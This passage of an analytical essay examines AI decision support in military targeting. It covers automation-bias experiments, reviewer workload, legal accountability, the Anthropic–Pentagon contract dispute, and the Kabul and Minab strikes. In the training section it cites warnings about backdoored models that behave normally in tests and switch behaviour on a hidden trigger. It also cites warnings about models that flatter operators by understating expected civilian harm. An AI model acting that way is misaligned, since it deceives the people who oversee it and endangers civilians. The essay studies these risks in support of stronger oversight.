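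*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. After AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. These figures include switches to both right and wrong answers, so they measure reliance on AI rather than error.

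In May 2025 the same two researchers and a colleague repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Across all the trials analyzed, including those in which the AI's advice was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians.

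This is encouraging and some of the best evidence available on future officers. It does not show that training made the difference, because the cadets also knew more about AI, did better in the practice rounds and took the test three years later. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which they treat as a sign of distrust. That figure is probably too high. The cadets' 516 trials roughly equal the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include rounds in which a cadet already agreed with the AI and kept the same answer.

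The experiment has a more serious gap for casualty estimates. It tested whether people follow a wrong recommendation, but not whether they notice a problem when the system gives no alert, as happens when a detection model misses a family.

Professional experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 percent to 20 among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 percent to 46 among very experienced ones. People need access to the evidence to make a real check, but access does not ensure that they make one. Unlike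 Holbrook's participants, these radiologists could compare each suggestion with the image in front of them, and their accuracy still fell.

Part of the effect seems to be ordinary deference to advice from any source. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or synthetic, with guidance that was wrong for 40 of them. People agreed with the wrong guidance on 17.9 of those 40 faces when it supposedly came from AI and on 16.7 when it supposedly came from humans, a difference that was not statistically significant. In an earlier study, people with no guidance misjudged about a third of such faces, or roughly 13 in 40, so the wrong AI guidance probably added about five errors per 40 faces.

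Human and robot advisers also had similar effects in *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025). After three months of working with one or the other, 62 American military cadets had to choose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in a hypothetical war. Thirty changed their answer after the adviser recommended minimizing total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and 28 of those changed again when the adviser recommended the opposite. The study had no group that answered three times without advice, so some of the changes may have come from repeated questioning.

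AI needs special oversight even though a colleague's wrong count would mislead an analyst almost as often. One flawed model can mislead every analyst who uses it, and software tends to be right often enough to discourage checking. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 research review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Better test results could therefore weaken the human check unless a command takes steps to keep it strong.

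None of these studies tested the people who certify harm estimates. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges about what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions, but their answers do not show how often a tired analyst would accept a wrong head count.

### Why a second check may add little

How much a human check helps depends heavily on how often the reviewer actually does it. Suppose software misses 10 percent of the groups of civilians, and a human analyst working alone also misses 10 percent. If their errors are independent, and staff count a site as empty only when both find nobody, the software and analyst together will miss 1 percent of the groups.

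Now suppose the analyst simply accepts the software's answer in some share of cases, *a*, and checks the others properly. If the software's miss rate is *m* and hers is *h*, the share of groups that both miss is

*m* × (*a* + (1 − *a*)*h*).

If she accepts the software's answer in 80 percent of cases, the share of civilian groups still missed after her review is 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1), or 8.2 percent. The table shows the result for 1,000 groups, of which the software misses 100.

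| How the analyst works | Groups she catches | Groups both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every case | 90 | 10 |
| Accepts 40 percent of answers unchecked | 54 | 46 |
| Accepts 80 percent of answers unchecked | 18 | 82 |
| Accepts 80 percent, but never misses anyone when she checks | 20 | 80 |

In the last row, the analyst accepts 80 percent of answers without checking them. Even if she learned to read the video perfectly, the number of missed groups would fall only from 82 to 80. If she instead halved the share of answers she accepts unchecked, it would fall to 46. Training analysts to read drone video better will therefore achieve little if they seldom look at the video.

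Even when the analyst checks everything, she can miss the same groups as the software. Suppose half of the 100 groups the software missed were under roofs. If she has only the same video, she cannot find those 50 either, and if she also misses one in ten of the others, 55 groups remain undetected. Finding the groups under roofs would require a different source of information.

It is sensible to have the reviewer record her own answer before she sees the software's, as is commonly proposed. But Holbrook's participants did this and then abandoned their answers, so the procedure also has to protect her first count. It could keep the higher of the two counts until a third person has examined the disagreement, so that she cannot remove people from the estimate just by changing her mind.

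That rule slows decisions. If the software and the analyst each wrongly report people at 5 percent of empty sites, and their errors are independent, nearly 10 percent of empty sites will need another look. In a slow campaign, the delay may matter little. During an attack, it could let a missile launcher get away, and a commander might reasonably want a faster way to settle disagreements.

Holbrook and colleagues also suggest requiring a period of thought before the AI's advice appears, or showing the advice only on request. Similar measures reduced overreliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals, but it is unknown whether they would work in an operations center.

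### Time per target

Checking 1,000 targets takes 333 hours at 20 minutes each, and less than six hours at 20 seconds each. The 20-minute figure is only an illustration, because the time needed depends on the target. An isolated radar may need less, and an apartment block may need several hours.

American forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. Shoker and Dorsey report more strikes in the first 100 hours than in the first six months of the campaign against the Islamic State. The pace then slowed, and over 38 days American forces struck more than 13,000 targets, an average of about 342 a day.

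| | Targets | Hours at 20 minutes each | Hours at 20 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, first day | 1,000 | 333 | 5.6 |
| Iran, average day in the first 38 | 342 | 114 | 1.9 |
| Reported Lavender list | 37,000 | 12,333 | 206 |

Checking the estimates for the first day's total would have taken 42 analysts, each doing nothing else for a full eight-hour shift. A team that size is large but possible for the American military, and on an average day 15 analysts would have been enough. A high tempo therefore doesn't by itself prove that nobody had time to check. A command that wants to keep both the tempo and the checks can use the tempo to work out how many reviewers it needs.

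Armed forces value this software partly because it saves staff, which leaves fewer people to review its harm estimates. Kahn and colleagues cite an Army corps in which 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. If those 20 people worked 12 hours each and did nothing except review harm estimates, they could spend about 14 minutes on each of 1,000 targets. But they would also have to find targets, choose weapons and brief commanders.

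Staff can prepare planned targets in advance, so some of the Iranian targets may have had weeks of review. A workable system would combine such a review with a short check just before the strike, in which the analyst looks only for what has changed. The Pentagon does not appear to have published how long its analysts spent on either step for the Iranian targets. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

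The best-known case of rushed review is Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly scored people in Gaza on how closely they resembled known militants. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorizing a strike. Just Security notes reports that operators often treated Lavender's recommendations as if they were human decisions.

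The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it did not use AI to identify militants, that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, also call the claim that operators had only seconds "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

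The officers described what happened in practice, so a written rule requiring independent examination does not settle the matter. Outsiders cannot resolve the dispute without records of how long analysts spent on each name and how often they rejected one. The two accounts also imply different remedies. If analysts were rushing, more staff would have helped. At 20 minutes a name, 50 analysts working eight hours a day could have reviewed the whole list in about a month. If commanders had accepted a low level of confidence, careful analysts would still have approved many of the same names, and only a stricter threshold would have changed the result.

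### The power to refuse

An analyst who doubts the software's estimate has to be able to block it without first proving it wrong, because she has the least time to find proof. Often she will have only a reason for suspicion, such as washing on a line outside a supposedly abandoned house. If she blocks the estimate, the strike should be treated as having no valid estimate yet, so that it waits or the decision moves to a higher level of command.

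Defaults of this kind contributed to deaths in 2003, when failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries played a part in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note that the units' established practice had favored the automated settings.

People can also be wrong to reject the software's output. When the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. It would therefore be safer to let one analyst add people to an estimate on her own authority, but require a second person's agreement to remove people the software had detected.

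Commanders can roughly gauge whether anyone uses this power by counting corrections. Suppose testing has shown that 5 percent of a tool's estimates are wrong, and analysts change two out of 1,000. About 50 of those 1,000 would be wrong, so at least 48 errors probably went uncorrected. A count near zero is a clear warning, but a higher count would not prove that the reviews were good, since analysts may alter correct estimates.

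### What training can cover

The Political Declaration of 2023 calls for training that enables personnel to understand the limits of military AI and reduce the risk of automation bias. Analysts who estimate civilian harm therefore need training on the particular tool they use. They should see the scenes it got wrong in testing, and new ones whenever an update changes its behavior. A general introduction to AI might even be counterproductive. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with a little background in AI switched their answers more often after AI advice than people with almost none, although the survey did not test the effect of a course.

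Practice with planted errors is probably more useful than lectures. Airport screeners already train this way, using software that inserts images of weapons into scans of ordinary bags. In exercises, a command could include test cases in which the software reports an occupied building as empty, then tell each analyst how many she caught. These cases would also measure the errors of omission that Kahn and colleagues could not test.

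Analysts should also know how much testing their version of the system has had. The West Point cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been tested extensively as when told that testing was still under way. That response is sensible only if the information about the tests is honest.

Users of language models need to learn to ask questions that don't suggest an answer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a model may give operators the answers they want, for instance by understating expected civilian harm that would complicate a mission. "Confirm that the building is empty" invites that kind of answer more than "Who might be in the building?" does. They also warn that people who repeatedly defer to a system may lose the skill to work without it. Regularly estimating civilian harm by hand would help analysts keep that skill and show a command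 how well its staff can work when the software fails.

### What training cannot repair

Training cannot make up for missing evidence. If no sensor has covered the inside of a building and nobody has spoken to its residents, even the best analyst can only report that she does not know. Training also will not reveal deliberate tampering. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe models that behave normally in tests and change their behavior when a hidden trigger appears. An analyst who had learned every known weakness of such a model would still have no reason to suspect the tampering.

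Fatigue is another limit. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of people searching for undersea threats, found that automatic cues did not improve performance at times of day when participants were alert. The cues did seem to help as people tired, because detection with them did not get worse. But tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. A supervisor who relies on analysts to say when they are unsure may therefore hear less doubt at the end of a night shift, when analysts should be less certain. Shorter shifts would address this more directly than another training course.

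Training also cannot protect analysts from bad orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that if a command's procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organization, not from individual bias. Errors caused by a quota also come from the organization. An analyst who must clear 180 estimates an hour has 20 seconds for each, however well she is trained.

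## Who answers for an estimate that AI helped to make

An analyst who has to clear 180 estimates an hour may still be the person who signed one that was wrong. The noncombatant clause called for overseers "who are responsible for such estimations". This could mean that the estimates were their job, or that they would be to blame if an estimate was wrong. The first meaning is more natural, since the clause describes people already in place before a strike. Whether anyone is to blame afterwards depends on military law, the law of war crimes and the rules on when a state must pay compensation.

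### Duty, crime and compensation

A command assigns the duty in advance by naming the person who must produce or approve the estimate. That person then knows that they have to check it, and investigators know whom to ask first. Being named does not show that the person did anything wrong, because a careful analyst can sign an estimate that turns out to be inaccurate. But it can have legal consequences, because American military law punishes dereliction of duty, including through neglect, and prosecutors have to show that the accused had the duty.

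Command responsibility covers breaches of the law by a commander's subordinates. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I require commanders to prevent and report such breaches. Commanders are liable if they knew, or had information that should have told them, that a subordinate was about to commit a breach and they did not take the feasible steps to stop it. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, treats this doctrine as the legal basis for accountability over AI-supported strikes. But the doctrine applies poorly to a wrong estimate, because software is not a subordinate and an analyst who makes an honest mistake has usually committed no breach. The commander who orders the strike answers more directly for that decision.

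Criminal liability requires a guilty state of mind. The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court and which the United States has not joined, makes it a crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. A commander who sincerely believed an estimate of zero did not have that knowledge. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia went somewhat further in its 2003 *Galić* judgment, holding that recklessness, but not negligence, can be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. A commander who knew that a tool could not detect people indoors, and still accepted its estimate of zero for an apartment block, would be at greater risk of conviction under that standard.

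Tech Justice Law Project's *Brief of Amici Curiae Human Rights and Technology Justice Organizations* (2026), written for five advocacy groups, argues that AI-accelerated attacks on civilians are war crimes. Some may be, but prosecutors would have to prove what the people behind each strike knew or intended. The speed of a campaign is evidence of how carefully people checked, but is not itself an offense.

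A state can be liable even if no individual is guilty. Under the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, which the United States ratified, a state is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. But lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake is a violation. Victims also rarely find a court that will hear them. After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of some of the dead sued both the United States and the companies that had built the ship's combat system. A federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). In a 1996 settlement with Iran, the American government agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability.

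### The reasonable commander

Courts judge a commander on what he knew, or should have known, when he decided. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg applied this rule to Lothar Rendulic, a German general who had destroyed much of northern Norway for fear of a Soviet advance that never came. It acquitted him on that charge because the danger had looked real to him at the time. The *Galić* judgment measured a commander against a reasonably well-informed person in his position who makes reasonable use of the available information. A commander therefore cannot defend himself by citing an AI estimate if the display or another officer gave him reason to doubt it.

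Relying on a tested system can meet this standard. Commanders rely on tables of weapon effects they have never checked, and they are not considered careless, because engineers built the tables from tests and recorded their limits. The same reasoning applies to an AI estimate if the tests cover the type of target and the software version in use, and nothing about the case suggests an error.

Reliance on a tool can also stop being reasonable. Suppose tests put a tool's error rate at 1 percent, and a spot check of 100 estimates from the field then finds five wrong. If the true rate were still 1 percent, five or more errors would occur in only about one in 300 such checks. A commander who has seen the spot check can no longer reasonably rely on the original test.

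The Cove describes a harder case, in which a commander receives a target recommendation from an ally's model, with a confidence score of 0.94 and 90 seconds to decide. He neither built nor reviewed the model. The score is of little use to him unless someone has shown that the model's scores are accurate for targets like this one. The article suggests that the legal officer ask whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful, and what the commander would ask if he had ten more seconds. The second question is a good practical test. If the answer could change the decision and the target will still be there in ten minutes, it is hard to call an immediate strike reasonable.

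### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias wrote in 2004 of a "responsibility gap" that opens when learning machines act in ways their makers cannot predict. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. For a casualty estimate, the argument goes like this:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they could have foreseen it and could have prevented it.
2. The analyst did not understand how the software reached its output, so she could not tell that it was wrong.
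3. The commander relied on the analyst, whose job it was to know.
4. The developer built a general tool and did not choose the target.
5. Software cannot deserve blame.
6. So nobody is to blame for the deaths.

The second and third premises are hard to reconcile. If the analyst had no way to judge the output, the commander could reasonably rely on her only if he did not know that and had no reason to find out. But an officer who runs a targeting staff has reason to find out whether his analysts can judge the output they use.

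The main reply is that blame attaches to the decision to rely on the system. Someone who signs a report in a language she can't read is at fault for signing it. Likewise, not knowing about the error does not excuse the analyst for vouching for the number. A developer who misdescribed what the tool can do is also at fault, even if he did not choose the target. The argument also leaves out the testers and the officials who approved the tool for this use.

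These replies leave two cases unresolved. In the first, everybody works carefully and a rare error kills people anyway. Nobody is to blame, which also happens with human analysts, but the deaths are a reason for the state to compensate the families whether or not it broke the law. In the second, more troubling case, several people each make a small mistake, none serious enough to punish, and together the mistakes are fatal. AI probably makes this more common because it spreads the work of one estimate over more people, some of them in companies outside the chain of command. Dorsey and Bo similarly warn that cognitive bias, system error and speed can distort accountability.

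Naming a responsible person in advance helps with the second case, since somebody then has to explain the result, but it can also produce a scapegoat. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when a system she barely controlled fails. To avoid this, a command would have to match each person's responsibility to her power. The analyst could answer for her check only if she was free to refuse the estimate, and whoever set the quota would answer for it.

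### One wrong estimate

In an invented case, a drone finds a missile launcher beside a farm store. The software detects no people in the store, the analyst enters a civilian harm estimate of zero after 40 seconds, and the commander approves the strike, which kills 12 displaced people asleep inside. Testers had warned in a report six months earlier that the model could not detect people under roofs, but the analyst's screen did not display the warning.

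| Person | What would point to fault | What would point away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Her training covered roofs, and she had time for another look | A quota left her 40 seconds, and she had no other source |
| Commander | He set the quota, or the launcher had been there for days | The launcher was about to fire |
| Tester | She left indoor scenes out and still called the tool fit for buildings | Her report stated the limit clearly |
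| Official who released the tool | He had read the report and approved the tool for buildings anyway | He approved it only for people in the open |
| Vendor | It advertised the tool as able to confirm that buildings are empty | It disclosed the limit to the buyer |

On the facts given, the tester did her job. The analyst is partly at fault, since nobody needs special training to know that an ordinary camera can't see through a roof. But the most serious error may be the official's, if he released the tool for use on buildings and left the warning in a report that no analyst would open. He never saw the farm, and an investigation that worked back from the strike through the chain of command could easily stop before it reached him.

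The wrong estimate might not make the strike unlawful. If the launcher was about to fire on a city, 12 deaths might not have been excessive even if the commander had expected them. He would still have had to consider a smaller weapon or a different angle of attack, but the false estimate of zero gave him no reason to. The vendor is the least likely to face a court. After *Koohi*, the families would have little chance of winning a suit against it in America, so it would be left to the government to enforce its contract with the vendor.

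### Records that would let investigators reconstruct the decision

Most of the entries in the table are questions of fact, and someone has to have kept the evidence. To reconstruct the decision about the farm store, investigators would need

- the exact version of the model, with its test report and approved uses;
- the images, messages and database entries it received, with their dates;
- the output as the analyst saw it, including any score or warning;
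- the analyst's own answer before she saw the output, any change she made, and how long she had the evidence open;
- the estimate that reached the commander, the legal advice he got, and the reason he gave for striking then.

Software can log most of this automatically, so the delay would be small. The Cove also proposes a spoken routine in which the operator states the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's identity and any doubts about its data. The commander then acknowledges each item by name before authorizing the strike. For urgent strikes, a shorter version would have the commander sign a checklist of the same four items. The review after the strike would record the model, the score and the checks people made. According to the article, if the Israeli military's account of Lavender is correct, the procedure was adequate but too poorly documented to withstand independent review.

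A log can show that the video was open for 40 seconds, but not that the analyst was watching it. Records of the decision are also of little use without records of the outcome, and Just Security's *How Iran, Anthropic-DoD Dispute Show the Need for Protective AI* describes civilian harm data as fragmented and largely absent from investigations.

The government may be the only party able to keep these records. The court file in Anthropic's lawsuit shows that the company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude or the risk score that a safeguard in the government version gives each prompt. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats the main facts in the file as undisputed. A deployed model does not change on its own, and Anthropic replaces it with a newly trained one instead of updating it. Investigators could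 therefore rerun an archived model on archived inputs if the Pentagon had kept both. They would still need the logged output, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also try to limit in advance what their products may do. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always ruled out two uses of Claude, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, according to the district court, Defense Secretary Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke a law that could compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused, and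 the designation followed. OpenAI accepted the "any lawful use" term (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed more about who could rule out certain military uses of AI than about the uses themselves. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a Pentagon spokesman as saying the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. But Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, objected to letting "any one company dictate a new set of policies" beyond those Congress had passed.

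This argument is strong in principle, because voters can remove a president but not a software company's board, and a commander who must answer for an operation needs to know that his tools will work during it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, stresses the uncertainty when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. Michael also testified that Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. If accurate, his testimony is the best evidence for the charge that the company wanted a veto.

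The company bases its case on reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he added that operational decisions belong to the military and that the company's two limits concerned broad areas of use. A manufacturer that knows how its product fails has good reason not to sell it for a purpose it considers unsafe, and the Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere.

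The limits gave Anthropic less power than either side's rhetoric implied, because they existed only in the contract. The district court found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not alter or shut down a deployed model. In August 2026 it set aside one of the two designations as unlawful retaliation. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, under a different law, by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority answered the point about access by saying that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version. The dissenting judge thought the law did not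 cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and it was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Neither ruling settles what counts as lawful use. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) noted in April that Congress had not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models or their reliability. Congress had passed very little on these questions, which weakens Michael's appeal to the policies it has passed. Much of the detail, including the noncombatant clause, came from executive policy, which the White House could withdraw on its own. NSPM-11 has since placed accountability in the chain of command and directed agencies to drop suppliers that repeatedly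 restrict government use. Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, points out in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Horowitz, that it is still unclear whether companies, the executive, the courts or Congress should set the limits.

### Why the limits hardly touched decision support

Even if Anthropic had won every point, its terms would have allowed the estimate for the farm store. A person approved that strike, so it did not involve an autonomous weapon. Amodei's February statement lists intelligence analysis and operational planning among the uses the company supports, and estimating civilian harm could fall under either.

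The fight was over using AI in fully autonomous weapons, which may not have been happening yet. According to the Congressional Research Service, no leading AI model was publicly known to be in an American autonomous weapon. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the military was still using Anthropic's technology in the Iran war, where AI was helping to identify targets. The Tech Justice Law Project brief, which supports neither party, mainly criticizes both sides for arguing about full autonomy without addressing the harm from AI that people already use to select targets.

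The brief overstates its case in arguing that forces can gain speed from AI only by neglecting the checks the law requires, since a command can employ more reviewers. But it is right to criticize the dispute's focus, because a rule against removing the human doesn't give a reviewer who has only 20 seconds any more time.

A supplier of decision-support models could write terms that forbid buyers to record "none detected" as "none present", require a test on casualty estimates before the model is used for them, or require known weaknesses to appear on the analyst's screen. But it could not see whether the buyer complied, and a buyer who disliked the terms could turn to a competitor. Disclosing a model's weaknesses depends less on the buyer's cooperation. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before operational use, without Anthropic's supervision. If Anthropic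 gave those testers a frank list of the model's failures, they would know to test it on buildings where the roof hides the people inside.

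## Why require both conditions: the argument tested on real strikes

The main reason to require both testing and trained oversight is that each can catch errors the other tends to miss. A frank list of a model's weaknesses would help testers, but an analyst would still have to find out whether the model is wrong about the house on her screen. Two American strikes, in Kabul and in the Iranian city of Minab, show that the errors caught by testing and those caught by oversight are not so clearly separate.

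### The argument in steps

The case for joining the two conditions runs as follows:

1. Forces must do everything feasible to verify targets and limit harm to civilians.
2. AI estimates are sometimes wrong in ways that users cannot see from the output.
3. Testing shows how often a tool fails and in what conditions, but not whether it has failed on the target at hand.
4. A trained person with other evidence can discover that a particular estimate is wrong, but seldom sees enough cases to notice a pattern of errors.
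5. Testing and trained oversight are usually both feasible.
6. So forces that rely on AI estimates must do both.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a tool misses 50 of 1,000 groups of civilians. Forty are indoors, where its camera cannot see them, and ten are in the open and have nothing in common. An analyst who checks the same video properly finds nine of the ten in the open but none of those indoors, so review alone leaves 41 groups undetected. Testing reveals that the tool misses people indoors. If the command then requires a second source of information for every building, and that source finds all 40 groups, testing without review leaves ten groups undetected, and testing with review leaves one.

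The third and fourth premises are generalizations with exceptions. The troops in Somalia who disconnected Maven's first algorithms noticed a pattern of failure without a formal test, and a test on a near copy of the target can reveal a lot about it. But for the argument to work, each safeguard only has to miss many errors that the other would catch, which seems true. The fifth premise is more doubtful when a missile crew is about to fire and nobody has time for a review.

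The argument also has a gap, because false information can make an estimate wrong even when the model is well tested and a person reviews its output. The model may process an outdated record exactly as designed, and a reviewer who reads the same record may agree with the resulting estimate. To close the gap, the tests have to cover the data as well as the model, and the reviewer needs a source that the model did not use.

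### Reasons of self-interest

Governments also have practical reasons to accept these conditions. In a 2022 plan quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin wrote that the professionalism needed to prevent civilian harm also made American forces effective. A missile that hits a school instead of a military target fails militarily too. Just Security adds that ignorance about civilians threatens American legitimacy, military cooperation and intelligence cooperation. An ally may share fewer building locations if it does not trust how the United States will use them.

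Political damage is harder to trace to one strike. After the school strike in Minab, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon to ask what part AI had played. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that President Trump and Vice President Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to their party's losses in the November midterm elections. But voters were judging the whole war, including its cost and length.

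Self-interest also protects people least where few outsiders are watching. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of an investigation by the Intercept and Airwars, quotes Katrina Manson as writing of Maven's early use in Somalia that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high" as in better-known conflicts. A government that tested its tools only to avoid embarrassment would test them least in such places, even though the legal duty to verify targets is the same everywhere.

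### Kabul, August 2021

On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. Three days later, American forces were looking for a white Toyota Corolla that intelligence had linked to a second attack. They found one and followed it by drone for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organization. Analysts saw him handle a computer bag and load containers of water into the car, which they mistook for explosives. When he pulled into the courtyard of his home, the strike team launched a missile, which killed him and nine other civilians. Seven of the dead were children, according to Lawfare, and the United States later called the strike a "tragic mistake".

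Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reported that November that he had found no violation of law. He attributed the deaths to errors in execution, combined with breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. A child was visible in the video about two minutes before the launch, though Said considered the child easy to miss in real time. He recommended countering confirmation bias, for example by placing someone with the team to question its conclusions. He also recommended sharing information better during missions and reviewing how teams check for civilians before they strike.

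Maven had no part in this strike, so there was no AI tool to test, but a command could still have tested its people. It could have shown strike teams video of a man running ordinary errands, given them a false tip about his car, and counted how many teams judged him a threat. A high count would have exposed a systematic weakness in human judgment. Such a weakness complicates the fourth premise, which treats people as the ones who correct individual errors, because in Kabul several people made the same error together for hours.

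More reviewers of the same kind would probably have added little, because they would have started from the same tip. Someone who had not heard it might have seen a man giving colleagues a lift and filling water containers. A detection model could have helped by drawing a box around the child while the team still had time to hold fire, but it could not have determined what was in the containers or what Ahmadi intended. The Kabul strike is therefore good evidence that human review needs structure and independence, but it provides little evidence of how much testing AI needs.

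### Minab, February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media put it at 168 children and 14 adults, according to KEYT, an American television station.

As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not published its findings. KEYT reports that investigators submitted them in April to Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. An official said the delay since then was due to a need to look further into failures that went back years. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Because the findings are unpublished, most public knowledge of the cause comes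 from unnamed officials.

American databases listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. In 2013 the school did share a compound with a Guard Corps base. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* describes images from 2016 that show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. By 2018 a satellite image showed brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings, according to a Bloomberg investigation relayed in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. In 2019 an analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

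Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on Maven, and that some users expected it to flag outdated records and contradictions. It is unclear why. Two of CNN's sources also said that senior commanders ignored warnings out of "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists, according to Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026).

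Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Officials quoted by The New York Times (2026) in March thought the cause was probably human error, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who agreed. These accounts are largely compatible. People let the record go out of date, and nobody has reported that Maven altered it. People relied too much on the software because they expected it to perform a check that it did not perform.

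In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that American forces had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object, and that their failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". Six months earlier, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The Pentagon declined to comment on the United Nations report.

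### What the conditions would have changed at Minab

The noncombatant clause was in force on the day of the strike, but it may not have applied, because recommending a target is different from estimating casualties. If analysts had classed the building as purely military, the standard worksheet would have left out the pupils anyway. It would stretch the text to say that staff who took the lack of a warning from Maven as reassurance were using the system to identify whether noncombatants were present.

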